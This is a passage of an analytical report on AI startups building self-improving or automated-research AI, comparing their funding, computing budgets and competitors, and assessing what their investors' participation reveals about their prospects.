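The efficient method gains the small laboratory 10 points, which halves its disadvantage from 20 points to 10 until the large laboratory adopts the method too. The gap then returns to 20 points, but the small laboratory keeps its gain. If 40 points is enough to build a good AI system for Japanese hospitals, the small laboratory has succeeded, even though it is as far behind as before. Sakana's goal of letting more countries build useful AI is therefore more plausible than the idea that efficiency alone would let them catch up with the leaders.

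Large companies also gain more from the same percentage improvement. AlphaEvolve, Google's AI system for designing algorithms, found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres. According to WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), this recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A 0.7% saving would free 7,000 chips for a company with a million, but only seven for a company with a thousand.

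Ha replies that scarcity leads to better ideas. At the symposium, he argued that biological intelligence arose because evolution favours creatures that do more with less, and described an experiment in which an AI designed simulated walking robots. When he limited the robot's body size, brain size and energy use, the AI designed a small robot that walked like an insect. When he removed the limits, it designed a brainless giant that fell over towards the goal.

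The experiment shows that limits can keep a search from stopping at a crude solution. But Ha chose those limits, and a rich laboratory could impose the same ones while running many more experiments. Sakana's advantage would have to come from its researchers' habits. People with little computing power have a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, which a company with spare chips may not bother to do. That is plausible, although large companies also want to cut their computing bills.

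The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* calls Sakana AI's approach plausible but finds no proof that it can offset the advantage of large data centres. Riethmüller shares this doubt in *AIs that program themselves* and notes that many other companies are experimenting with self-improvement. The underlying scientific question is whether running more copies of a model yields more intelligence than making the model larger, given the same amount of computing, and *From AGI to ASI* lists this as an open problem.

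Sakana is not relying entirely on self-improvement. In September it set up a separate Frontier Intelligence Group to look for alternatives to today's AI designs. Sakana AI (2026) says the next breakthrough could come from recursive self-improvement but "may also come from somewhere else".

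## How the companies compare in money, computing power and competition

Noeri, Recursive and Sakana are among many young AI companies that have attracted large investments. Kahn (2026) calls these companies "neolabs" in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* and notes that veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of them. Only some neolabs are trying to build AI that improves AI.

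### Which companies are pursuing self-improvement

Discovery Loop is the company most like Recursive. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded it in August with three long-time Google colleagues, and on 2 December it announced a seed round of $1.2 billion. Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that its agents have run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its models and infrastructure. This is automated AI research, but Dean doesn't define a loop or give any results, so the count doesn't show how much computing the work took. One chip could run 5,000 five-minute experiments in 17 days, while 5,000 week-long training runs would need far more computing power.

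Mirendil wants to sell automated AI research to other organisations. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, worked at Google and then spent about a year at Anthropic. According to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026), the company's software would design experiments, search for good settings, evaluate models and run the next round of training. A university biology laboratory could then build a model of a drug target without a machine learning team. Mirendil's method is therefore close to Recursive's, but its business is closer to Noeri's.

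Ricursive Intelligence, a different company from Recursive, wants to extend AI self-improvement to hardware. Its AI helps design chips, and better chips could train better AI. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview*, the company's announcement, describes the first step, an open-weight language model. A private version of the model powers the company's chip design platform. Each round of improvement would be slow, because a new chip usually takes more than a year to design and manufacture.

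Three smaller companies are closer to Noeri. NeoCognition (2026) raised $40 million in April for agents that learn on the job and become specialists. Deep Cogito sells a platform on which businesses build custom models from their own data. SiliconANGLE names the security company Zscaler as a user, but Zscaler is also an investor, so its use of the platform is weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected customer's would be.

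The third, Poetiq, raised $45.8 million and applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to a system that builds agents around other companies' models. With GPT-5.2, the system scored 75%, 16 points above the previous best, on the public questions of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This result shows that a good scaffold, the software built around a model, can improve the model's performance a lot. To show recursion, Poetiq would have to show that its system had become better at building scaffolds.

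Ineffable Intelligence is harder to classify. David Silver, who left Google DeepMind to start it, intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. SiliconANGLE groups Ineffable with Recursive as a developer of self-improving AI, which is true in the everyday sense that its models would improve through their own trial and error. But if people design the training procedure and the reward, this is no more recursive than the training of Orchestrator-8B. Ineffable is better described as a large, speculative investment in research, unless its AI also invents better training methods.

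The same goes for AMI Labs, founded by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to build world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, trains its own models and sells tools that let people adapt models themselves. Adaption Labs is closer to Noeri because it works on AI that keeps adapting after release.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | What it improves | First customer | Public evidence |
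|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noeri | November 2026 | $110 million | Not disclosed | Menlo Ventures | Customers' AI systems, in use | None named | The founders' earlier papers |
| Recursive | May 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion | GV, Greycroft | Methods for training and running AI | None named; Flint is free | Three benchmark records and Flint |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | Its own models and infrastructure | A few unnamed companies have seen early results | A count of loops, without results |
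| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins | Customers' models, through automated research | None; no product at launch | None at launch |
| Ineffable | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | About $5 billion | Early investors included Flying Fish | Models that learn by trial and reward | None named | The founders' earlier work at DeepMind |
| Sakana | November 2025 | $135 million | $2.6 billion | Investors included MUFG and Khosla Ventures | Scaffolds and, more recently, weights | Sells to businesses | Darwin Gödel Machine, AI Scientist, MASS |

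Sakana's row shows its last funding round.

If the stated valuations include the new money, investors bought 14% of Recursive, 20% of Mirendil and about 22% of Ineffable. Discovery Loop would be worth between $5.5 billion and $8.6 billion if it also sold between 14% and 22%, though it may have made a different kind of deal.

### What the money can buy

Recursive raised 5.9 times as much as Noeri, and its agreement with Amazon alone is worth 3.7 times Noeri's entire round. Recursive chose to put most of its funding into that agreement, an approach Richard Socher described as "less about headcount and more about agent count" in an interview quoted in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026). Recursive also says this is the smallest such agreement it will sign, so the gap with Noeri will probably grow.

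Noeri has not disclosed how much it will spend on computing. Suppose it spends half of the $110 million:

chip-hours = $55 million ÷ price per chip-hour

chips running all year = chip-hours ÷ 8,760

| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Chips running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 27.5 million | 3,100 |
| $2.50 | 22.0 million | 2,500 |
| $3.00 | 18.3 million | 2,100 |

The $3 hourly rate used in earlier examples may now be slightly high. Rental rates for AI chips were falling in early December, according to a report by The Information that appears in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Noeri could benefit from the fall because it has just raised its money, but a company that signed a long contract at the old price would not. At $3, half of Discovery Loop's round would rent about 22,800 chips for a year, about eleven times as many as half of Noeri's round would.

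#### What it costs to train a model from scratch

Ricursive's Ripple-65B helps show what such sums can achieve. The company put its entire cost at $32 million, including early experiments, data and all stages of training. A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed for the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

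Ripple has 65 billion weights and trained on 12 trillion tokens, so this stage took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Ricursive reports using 40% of its chips' theoretical capacity. If the chips were H100s, the stage took about 3.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $10 million at $3 per chip-hour. On this estimate, less than a third of the $32 million went on the biggest training run.

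Noeri could therefore afford to train a model like Ripple, which scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line test. The previous best American open-weight model, Reflection's Beam, scored 80.1 and has almost eight times as many weights. Ricursive estimates that Beam cost ten times as much as Ripple, based on Reflection's reported commitment to spend $150 million a month on computing and Beam's two months of training. The estimate is rough because Reflection may have used some of that computing power for other work. Noeri's whole round would cover about 22 days of spending at $150 million a month.

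More efficient training also lets a company do more with the same budget. Ricursive improved an open-source training recipe step by step, cutting the computing needed to reach a given level of coding performance to as little as one-sixteenth. A 16-fold saving is larger than the gap between Noeri's budget and Discovery Loop's. But richer companies can copy Ricursive's published changes, as they can Sakana's methods.

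The same experiments help explain why companies that automate AI research want so many chips. Ricursive tested each change on small models first. One change helped the small models but did nothing for a model with 4 billion weights, while another helped only the larger model. A system that ran only small experiments would have kept the first change and discarded the second. Avoiding both mistakes takes larger experiments, which need more chips.

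### Why tuning a model takes less computing

Noeri can start with models that other companies have already paid to train. By the same rule of thumb, training an 8-billion-weight model on another billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 34 chip-hours under the same assumptions. At $3 an hour, that costs roughly $100. Ripple's first stage of training took 97,500 times as much computing, because its model has about 8 times as many weights and was trained on 12,000 times as many tokens.

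Tuning by reinforcement learning takes more computation per token because the model also has to generate its attempts, but the short SDPO runs by Hübotter and colleagues each took only about 24 chip-hours. Changes to instructions or tools require no training.

"Lightweight updates", which Noeri lists among its research topics, can also reduce the memory needed for training. Ordinary training stores several numbers for each weight, including how far to move it and a record of recent movements. This typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, which is too much for one 80-gigabyte H100. In the most common version of lightweight updates, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts a small number of extra ones. The fixed weights need only 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. If there are 1% as many extra weights as original ones, they add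 about 1.3 gigabytes, and the job fits on one chip with plenty of room for the text being processed.

These savings apply to each model, but Noeri wants many customers to have many models. Suppose 500 customers each retrain one small model every week. At 34 chip-hours per run, they would use about 880,000 chip-hours a year, costing $2.6 million. If the software needed 20 trial runs to find a good version each week, the cost would rise to about $53 million, almost all of the computing budget assumed above. Noeri could pass this cost on to its customers, but it would have to show each customer that the weekly improvement was worth more than about $2,000.

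Noeri's smaller round may reflect its product's needs more than a lack of investor confidence. A company can do a lot with 2,000 chips if it is improving existing models, but it would soon need more if it were trying to outdo the best general models.

### Competition from labs that automate their own research

The largest AI companies are also automating AI research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

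If Claude did 26% of the research work without taking up any staff time, the staff could complete about 1.35 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the other 74%.

OpenAI instead measures the share of assigned tasks that its agents complete. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, it estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

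A rise from 23% to 46% can more than double the benefit, because someone has to check the result whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's work takes half an hour:

time saved per task = success rate × 3 hours − 0.5 hours

At a 23% success rate, the researcher saves an average of 11 minutes a task. At 46%, the saving is 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may give better agents harder work, in which case a rising success rate would understate the agents' progress.

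The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A startup could afford the same usage. For the 19 people in Noeri's founding team, it would cost $11.4 million a year, about a tenth of the $110 million round. For Discovery Loop's 43 people, a year of it would cost about 2% of the company's money.

The largest labs have more important advantages than money to spend on agents. They can use their best models before outsiders can, test ideas on large training runs, and let agents learn from years of internal code and failed experiments. They can also put a successful idea into the next version of a model that millions of people already pay for. Recursive has to match at least some of these advantages before its models can compete with the best.

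The labs' terms of service also restrict how startups can use the labs' models to build competing AI. This gives companies such as Recursive and Ricursive a reason to train their own models, even if the first ones are weaker. It also creates an opening for Mirendil, which would sell a kind of research software that the labs mostly keep for themselves, though that opening will close if the labs decide to sell such software too.

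### Competition for customers who want their own AI

Noeri's more direct competitors are companies that help customers adapt AI. Wheatley points out that Thinking Machines, like Noeri, has argued for a future with many models. Customers of its Tinker service, which has been generally available since December 2025, write the training procedure and choose the data, and Thinking Machines runs the job on its chips. Tinker is therefore most useful to companies with their own machine learning engineers, whereas Noeri is trying to automate much of those engineers' work.

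That difference may not last. A general coding agent could read a company's records of failures, write a training procedure, run it on Tinker and test the result. The company would then have a basic version of Noeri's loop, built from two services that anyone can buy. Noeri would need to choose better changes than such an agent, or make its changes safer and easier to approve.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the further advantage of letting customers tune models on the cloud platforms where many businesses already keep their data. A bank that has spent a year approving one cloud supplier may prefer its tuning service to a slightly better one from a six-month-old startup. Specialist platforms are also well funded. Baseten, which provides infrastructure, tools and expertise for companies that use AI, raised $3 billion, about 27 times Noeri's round, in the week to 5 December, according to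 AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026).

AI labs sell customisation too, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its models for years. Dina reports that, according to Guestrin, companies now have to "pay more for the best model" or accept worse results from a cheaper one. A lab has little reason to recommend a competitor's model, even one that would do the job at a tenth of the price. Noeri can make a good case against the labs here, because it works with both closed and open-weight models and can recommend whichever is best for the customer.

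This neutrality is valuable only if Noeri can keep it. Noeri's investors sell chips, networking equipment and data services, though none of the eight depends mainly on selling a leading closed model. A cloud platform that offers models from many companies can also be fairly neutral about which model a customer picks, as long as the customer runs it on that platform.

### Evidence or fashion

So many of these companies may have raised so much in one year because investors saw good evidence that AI can now do AI research. Investors may also have been following famous researchers and a popular label. Both explanations can apply to the same round, but they lead to different expectations about what happens next.

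The evidence for automated research became much stronger in 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures rose quickly, Recursive beat public records, and Prime Intellect found that ordinary agents could recover most of two years of human progress on one training task. Two founders, Neyshabur and Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025, before most of the public evidence existed, and may have known how well its internal tools worked. But founders with $200 million in funding don't have to be very certain to take the risk.

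The public evidence mostly arrived too late to explain the earlier funding rounds. Ineffable raised its money in April, Recursive's round became public in May and Mirendil's in June. Recursive published its first results four weeks after its launch, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures came out in the autumn. Investors may have seen private demonstrations before they committed.

Investors didn't require published results before funding a very large round. Sakana had already published the Darwin Gödel Machine and two versions of the AI Scientist when it raised $135 million in November 2025. Discovery Loop raised almost nine times as much without publishing any results. Sakana may have needed less money, though, and it raised its round a year earlier, when investors had less reason to believe in automated research.

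Ineffable raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, for a company built around reinforcement learning rather than automated research. Silver led some of DeepMind's best-known work, and three of the new co-founders worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Reputation also seems to have mattered at Discovery Loop. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) describes the round as "priced on the pedigree" of its founders and calls the company's commercial plans undefined.

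The founders' good reputation is still some evidence that they will succeed. Dean and his colleagues built much of the software Google runs on, and people who have repeatedly solved hard engineering problems are more likely to solve the next one. But this is evidence about the people, and it would be just as strong if they had founded a company to do something else.

The companies also share people, research and investors, so their rounds are less independent than they look. The founders of Discovery Loop, Ineffable, Mirendil, Recursive and Sakana all include former Google or DeepMind researchers. Recursive and Sakana both have roots in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Noeri comes from a different academic group, at Stanford and the University of Washington, but Choi has co-written papers on automated AI research and recursive improvement.

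Alphabet, Google's parent, still has a financial interest in the work of many people who left. It invested in Discovery Loop directly and in Recursive through GV, and Ineffable runs on Google Cloud, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Khosla Ventures backed Sakana and Discovery Loop, Kleiner Perkins backed Mirendil and Discovery Loop, and Nvidia owns shares in at least four of the six companies in the table. Because the investors overlap in this way, the six rounds are much weaker evidence than six independent decisions would be.

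Fame and a general belief in AI research probably explain the size of the earlier rounds better than the companies' own results do. The case for automated research has since become strong, but much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the startups will have to compete with.

Later rounds should help show whether investors care mainly about evidence or are following fashion. If they care mainly about evidence, companies with good results should raise money at higher valuations and those without results should struggle, regardless of how well known their founders are. If they are following fashion, valuations across the group should rise and fall together, whatever each company has achieved. Terms that release money only when a system passes a technical test would also show that an investor is paying for evidence.

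An even more useful test would directly compare Recursive's system with a leading general model in ordinary agent software, giving both the same new research problem and the same number of chips. If the general model did as well, automated research would still work, but there would be little reason to value Recursive's version at billions of dollars. Noeri's customers could run a cheaper test by giving one copy of an agent to Noeri and another to their own engineers using a coding agent, then comparing quality and cost after three months.

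## What the venture firms' participation shows

Until someone runs such comparisons, outsiders may rely instead on the fact that five venture firms invested in Noeri. How much this should raise their opinion of the company depends on how likely the same firms would have been to back a worse one.

### When an investment is a signal

The economist Michael Spence set out the basic theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is, so they can use a degree as evidence. If able students find the course easier, more of them will finish it, and employers can learn something from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone would have a degree and employers would learn nothing from it.

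Winning over a careful investor works like the degree, because promising startups should find it easier than weak ones. Investors have reason to be careful, since they lose money on bad companies.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 startups like Noeri are promising, and that a selective investor would back 60% of the promising ones and 30% of the others. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) The investor would back 12 promising companies and 24 unpromising ones:

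chance that a backed company is promising = 12 ÷ (12 + 24) = 33%

A less selective investor might back 60% of the promising companies and 55% of the others. Of the 56 companies it backed, 12 would be promising. That is 21%, compared with 20% of all the companies, so its investment would be hardly any evidence that a company is promising.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply repeatedly in terms of odds:

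odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an investment if the company is promising divided by the probability if it isn't. For the selective investor, the ratio is 2 (60 ÷ 30), so an investment raises the odds that the company is promising from 1:4 to 1:2. For the other investor, the ratio is only 1.09.

A venture firm can also back a company it thinks will probably fail. If success would return 20 times the investment and failure would return nothing, a 5% chance of success is enough for the firm to break even on average.

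If someone already rates Noeri highly because of its founders' careers, raising that estimate because the same careers impressed investors would count the same evidence twice. The investment adds evidence only to the extent that it reflects what the firms learned in private, for example from demonstrations or from talking to possible customers.

### Why five investors are not five signals

If five selective investors each decided independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 32, and the estimate would rise from 20% to 89%. But in a typical round, the other firms know that the lead has already committed, and some may join mainly for that reason.

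| How the other four firms decide | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is promising |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 32 | 89% |
| Each joins 80% of promising and 70% of unpromising companies that the earlier firms backed | 3.4 | 46% |
| Each always follows the lead | 2 | 33% |

Each firm can act reasonably by following other investors and still leave outsiders with little information. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that once a few people have made the same choice, the next person may sensibly copy them despite having private doubts. Those doubts stay private, and everyone later in the line copies a choice based on what the first few people knew.

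Noeri's investors had many earlier connections. Madrona and NEA both backed Guestrin's previous company, and Madrona and Wing both invested in Snowflake before it went public. Menlo and Wing had also invested together in Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. These connections make it unlikely that the investors made five separate judgements, though they don't prove that any of them followed another. Menlo may have relied on Madrona and NEA, which had known Guestrin longer.

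Refusals are also evidence, but companies rarely announce them. The selective investor in the example turns down 40% of promising companies and 70% of the others, so each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.57. If five such investors independently said yes and five said no, the estimate would be about 33%, the same as after a single yes. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how many firms declined to invest in Noeri.

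### Menlo and its stake in Anthropic

Menlo's decision matters most because the lead investor usually does the most checking. It is also the hardest to interpret, because Menlo owns a very valuable stake in Anthropic, one of the few companies whose power Noeri's founders say they want to limit.

Menlo first invested in Anthropic in 2023, when the company had no product or revenue, and has taken part in every round since its Series D in 2024, according to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). It led the Series D with $750 million, at a valuation of $18.4 billion. A TechCrunch article in StrictlyVC's *Semi Stocks Take a Header* describes this as a "bet-the-firm" investment.

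Menlo's investment in Anthropic paid off. The stake was worth about $14 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November. Seyfferth (2026), in *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert*, cites a Reuters estimate that Menlo owns about 1.5% of the company, worth more than $20 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, puts the stake at $25 billion after the first week of trading. The two figures are compatible, since Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of that week and 1.5% of that is $24 billion.

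In July 2024, Menlo and Anthropic also launched the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic describes as a $100 million initiative, financed by Menlo, for startups that build with Anthropic's technology. The fund has backed more than 60 companies, and Cryptonomist (2026) estimates that it has invested about $250 million in total. Goodfire was one of the first companies it backed. Anthropic then joined Goodfire's next round, which was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic is not among Noeri's named backers.

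#### How costly the investment was

Menlo can afford to lose its investment in Noeri. In June, it announced $3 billion for two new funds, its largest raise ever. If it supplied half of Noeri's round, or $55 million, that would be less than 2% of the new money.

The partners' own loss would be smaller still, because venture partners mostly invest other people's money. They often contribute only about 2% themselves, which in this case would be $1.1 million. But they usually keep about a fifth of a fund's profits, so a bad choice uses up money that could have earned them far more. A partner who joins a startup's board also gives up time that could go to another company.

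Having $3 billion to invest could make a firm less selective, and so could the success of Anthropic's other backers. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms were in line to make ten times their money or more. Returns like these give every venture firm a reason to back the next AI lab with famous founders, whether or not the lab is promising. As more firms do so, each investment becomes weaker evidence of a lab's promise.

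#### What Menlo looks for

In its June announcement, Menlo says that its fund for young companies, which invests up to Series A, looks for small teams with "technical insight and early signs of product-market pull", meaning evidence that customers want the product. If that fund invested in Noeri, Menlo may have seen customer interest that isn't public. But Menlo is also willing to invest without such evidence, as it did in Anthropic. It attributes that decision mainly to the quality of the founding team, which it calls "arguably the most accomplished researchers in the field".

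Noeri fits the same pattern, with two well-known professors and a team of respected researchers. Menlo's record suggests that these people alone could have persuaded the firm to invest, whatever it thought of their method.

#### A hedge or a complement

Menlo might have invested in Noeri to hedge its stake in Anthropic. If businesses moved from a few large models to many small ones, Anthropic could lose sales while Noeri gained customers.

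The amounts make this unconvincing. If Anthropic's shares fell by 20%, Menlo's stake would lose about $5 billion, and a $55 million investment in Noeri would have to grow more than ninetyfold to make up for it. A general fall in demand for AI would probably hurt both companies. The gains and losses might also belong to different people, because each venture fund has its own investors and Menlo built much of its Anthropic stake before it raised its newest funds.

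Noeri could instead complement Anthropic by helping companies that have struggled to get good results from Claude. The Anthology Fund supports businesses that build on Anthropic's models, so Menlo has invested on this reasoning before.

But Noeri also promises to cut what customers spend on large models. The travel insurer in the earlier example cut its spending on the large model from $10,000 a month to $2,000. To earn as much as before, the large model's owner would need the insurer to find five times as much difficult work for it. That could happen if cheap, reliable agents persuaded the insurer to automate other departments, but it is a lot to expect from one customer. Any spending by a company that had never used a large model, however, would be a gain for the model's owner.

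Noeri could simply be one more AI investment for Menlo, with no special role in protecting or promoting the firm's Anthropic stake. Menlo seems to be buying shares in many kinds of AI company, some of which help Anthropic and some of which make it easier to replace. It has backed OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models from many companies, including Anthropic's rivals. VCBacked, a directory of startup funding, lists a $130 million round in July for Prime Intellect, whose speedrun experiment tested 18 models as researchers. Menlo appears to have been among the investors.

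#### A possible conflict of interest

Noeri's customers rely on it to recommend the best model for each job, but its lead investor, Menlo, owns a stake in Anthropic and would profit if they chose Claude. That stake is worth more than 200 times Noeri's funding round, which makes the conflict of interest look severe.

Menlo would gain little from biased recommendations because it owns such a small fraction of Anthropic. Suppose Menlo owns 10% of Noeri and Noeri is worth $550 million, as in the invented example of a venture round. If customers discovered the bias and Noeri lost a tenth of its value, Menlo would lose $5.5 million. For a 1.5% stake in Anthropic to gain that much, Anthropic's value would have to rise by about $370 million. If the market values Anthropic at 20 times its annual sales, that would take over $18 million in extra sales a year. Noeri's customers are unlikely to buy that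 much more from Anthropic soon, but they might if Noeri grows large.

Confidential information is a more immediate concern. An investor with a seat on Noeri's board could learn where Claude performs badly, which customers are leaving it and which small models are replacing it, all of which would be useful to Anthropic. Menlo and Noeri could also disagree about training small models on a large model's answers, which can be a cheap way to make a specialised model but may break the terms set by the large model's owner.

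In its June announcement, Menlo presents its closeness to Anthropic as an advantage that gives it "a rare vantage point on the model layer", and doesn't mention conflicts of this kind. The firm also says that every founder it backs "makes the whole network smarter, and that edge flows to everyone in it". That may appeal to founders, but a customer of Noeri would want to know exactly what members of the network share with each other.

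Noeri's design offers some protection against biased recommendations. Customers approve each change and can see what it costs, so they should notice a needlessly expensive model. Noeri could go further by publishing how often it recommends each company's models. Protecting confidential information would take a separate rule, such as keeping customer data out of board papers.

### Madrona, NEA and Guestrin's earlier company

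In 2013, Madrona and NEA provided the first $6.75 million for GraphLab, which Guestrin later sold to Apple under the name Turi. They invested again in 2015 in an $18.5 million round led by Vulcan Capital, which managed money for Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire put the price of the 2016 sale at about $200 million, nearly eight times what the company had raised in those two rounds.

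The two firms therefore know how Guestrin hires, handles bad news and treats investors, which a CV wouldn't show. Their decision to back him again is evidence in his favour. This evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew whether every firm that profited from Turi had the chance to invest in Noeri, and whether any declined.

Madrona has other ties to Guestrin through the University of Washington, where both of Noeri's founders used to work. The firm has long invested in companies from the university, including OctoML, whose co-founder Tianqi Chen had created XGBoost with Guestrin while he was Guestrin's doctoral student. Nvidia bought OctoML in 2024. Guestrin spoke at Madrona's summit this September, when Noeri was about four months old, but this is weak evidence that Madrona shares his views on concentrated AI, since investors often invite founders they know to speak.

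The venture firms' participation is better evidence that they trust the founder than that they believe in his technical idea. The more a firm trusts a founder, the more likely it is to back him even if his idea is unsound, so its investment is weaker evidence for the idea. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Noeri's approach is sound. If Madrona would back Guestrin 85% of the time when his idea was sound and 75% of the time when it wasn't, its investment would raise the outsider's estimate only to 53%.

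Paul Gompers, Will Gornall, Steven Kaplan and Ilya Strebulaev surveyed 885 venture investors for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020), and 47% named the team as the most important factor in their choices. Putting the team first makes sense for a company less than a year old, which may change its product several times. Investors in Noeri could make money even if its present method failed, as long as the founders found a better one.

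Noeri's idea also somewhat resembles Turi's. Turi sold tools that helped programmers build machine learning into their products, and Noeri wants to help businesses build their own AI. Madrona and NEA may believe in this market as well as in Guestrin. But Turi's tools didn't improve themselves, so its success is weak evidence that Noeri's can. NEA has also invested in Sakana, which suggests an interest in self-improving AI generally more than a preference for Noeri's version.

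Kindred's and Wing's participation is less informative because both firms specialise in young companies, so a new AI lab is an ordinary investment for them. Neither has a history with the founders like Madrona's, so their judgement is less influenced by old loyalties but probably also less well informed.

### Do reputable investors predict success?

Companies backed by experienced venture firms succeed more often, for two likely reasons that have different implications for Noeri. Experienced firms may get to invest in better companies, in which case their investment is evidence of a company's quality. They may also improve companies by finding staff and customers or replacing weak managers, which would help even an ordinary company.

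Morten Sørensen separated the effects of selection and help in *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007). Companies with experienced backers differ from the start from those with inexperienced backers, in ways that researchers can't see, so comparing the two groups isn't enough. Sørensen used the fact that investors compete for startups and startups compete for investors. An investor of middling experience gets better companies in a market with few stronger rivals than in one with many, for reasons unrelated to how much help that investor gives. Sørensen found that both selection and help raised the chance of going public, and that selection mattered almost twice as much. If companies with experienced backers went public 9 percentage points more often, for example, about 6 points would come from selection and 3 from help.

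In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend separated the effect of investors' help from their skill at choosing companies. They studied what happened when new airline routes shortened the journey between investors and companies those investors had already backed. Because the investments came before the routes, selection couldn't explain any later change. The companies went on to produce more patents and were more likely to go public or be acquired, which suggests that closer involvement helps.

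Menlo says it helps its companies recruit engineers and meet customers, which could be valuable to Noeri. Madrona's and NEA's experience with Turi might also be useful, since both firms have seen Guestrin turn academic research into a product.

#### How much a good record proves

Menlo's success with Anthropic may have done more to improve its access to good companies than to prove its skill at choosing them. Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020) that venture firms whose first investments did well continued to do better than others, although the advantage faded. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which the firms didn't continue to do. Their later advantage seems to have come from the better opportunities that early success brought them.

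Menlo describes much the same process when it writes that "strong portfolios attract strong founders". Its recent reputation also depends heavily on one company, Anthropic. The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026) calls the new $3 billion "funded, in effect, by a single bet". The Anthropic investment shows that Menlo was willing to take a risk that others avoided, but one success, even an enormous one, is a small sample for judging how often Menlo is right.

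Founders will accept a lower price for their shares to get a well-known backer. In *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004), David Hsu examined startups that had received several competing offers. The startups were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputable firm, and such firms paid 10–14% less for shares. If a less well-known firm had valued Noeri at $500 million, Menlo could have won the deal with a valuation of $430 million to $450 million. The lower price would make the investment attractive to Menlo even at a lower chance of success, so Menlo's participation would be slightly weaker evidence of Noeri's prospects.

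A venture firm's reputation may also matter less when the founder has already succeeded. Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein found in *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (2006) that founders who had taken one company public had a 30% chance of doing so with their next, compared with 18% for first-time founders. Backing from a leading venture firm improved the odds for first-time founders and for those who had failed before, but not for those who had already succeeded. Guestrin's earlier company, Turi, wouldn't count as a success by that definition, because Apple bought it before it went public. If the pattern also holds for founders who sold their companies profitably, Menlo's reputation adds little to what Guestrin's record already shows about Noeri's chances.

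## What Nvidia, Cisco and Snowflake gain from investing

A venture firm such as Menlo profits from Noeri only if the company's shares become more valuable. Nvidia, Cisco and Snowflake could also profit by selling more of their own products, so each might sensibly invest even if it expected little from the shares. This makes their participation harder to interpret than Menlo's.

### Four motives

Strategic investors usually have at least one of four business reasons for buying shares in a startup. Each leaves different evidence.

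| Motive | How the investor gains | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The startup or its customers buy the investor's products | A commitment to buy, or an investment paid partly in credits |
| Distribution | The investor offers the startup's software to its own customers, which makes its platform more useful | Joint sales, or a version of the software built into the platform |
| Early sight | The investor learns which methods work before its rivals do | A seat at board meetings, or joint research |
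| Option to acquire | The investor has a head start if it later wants to buy the company | A right to hear of rival bids or match them |

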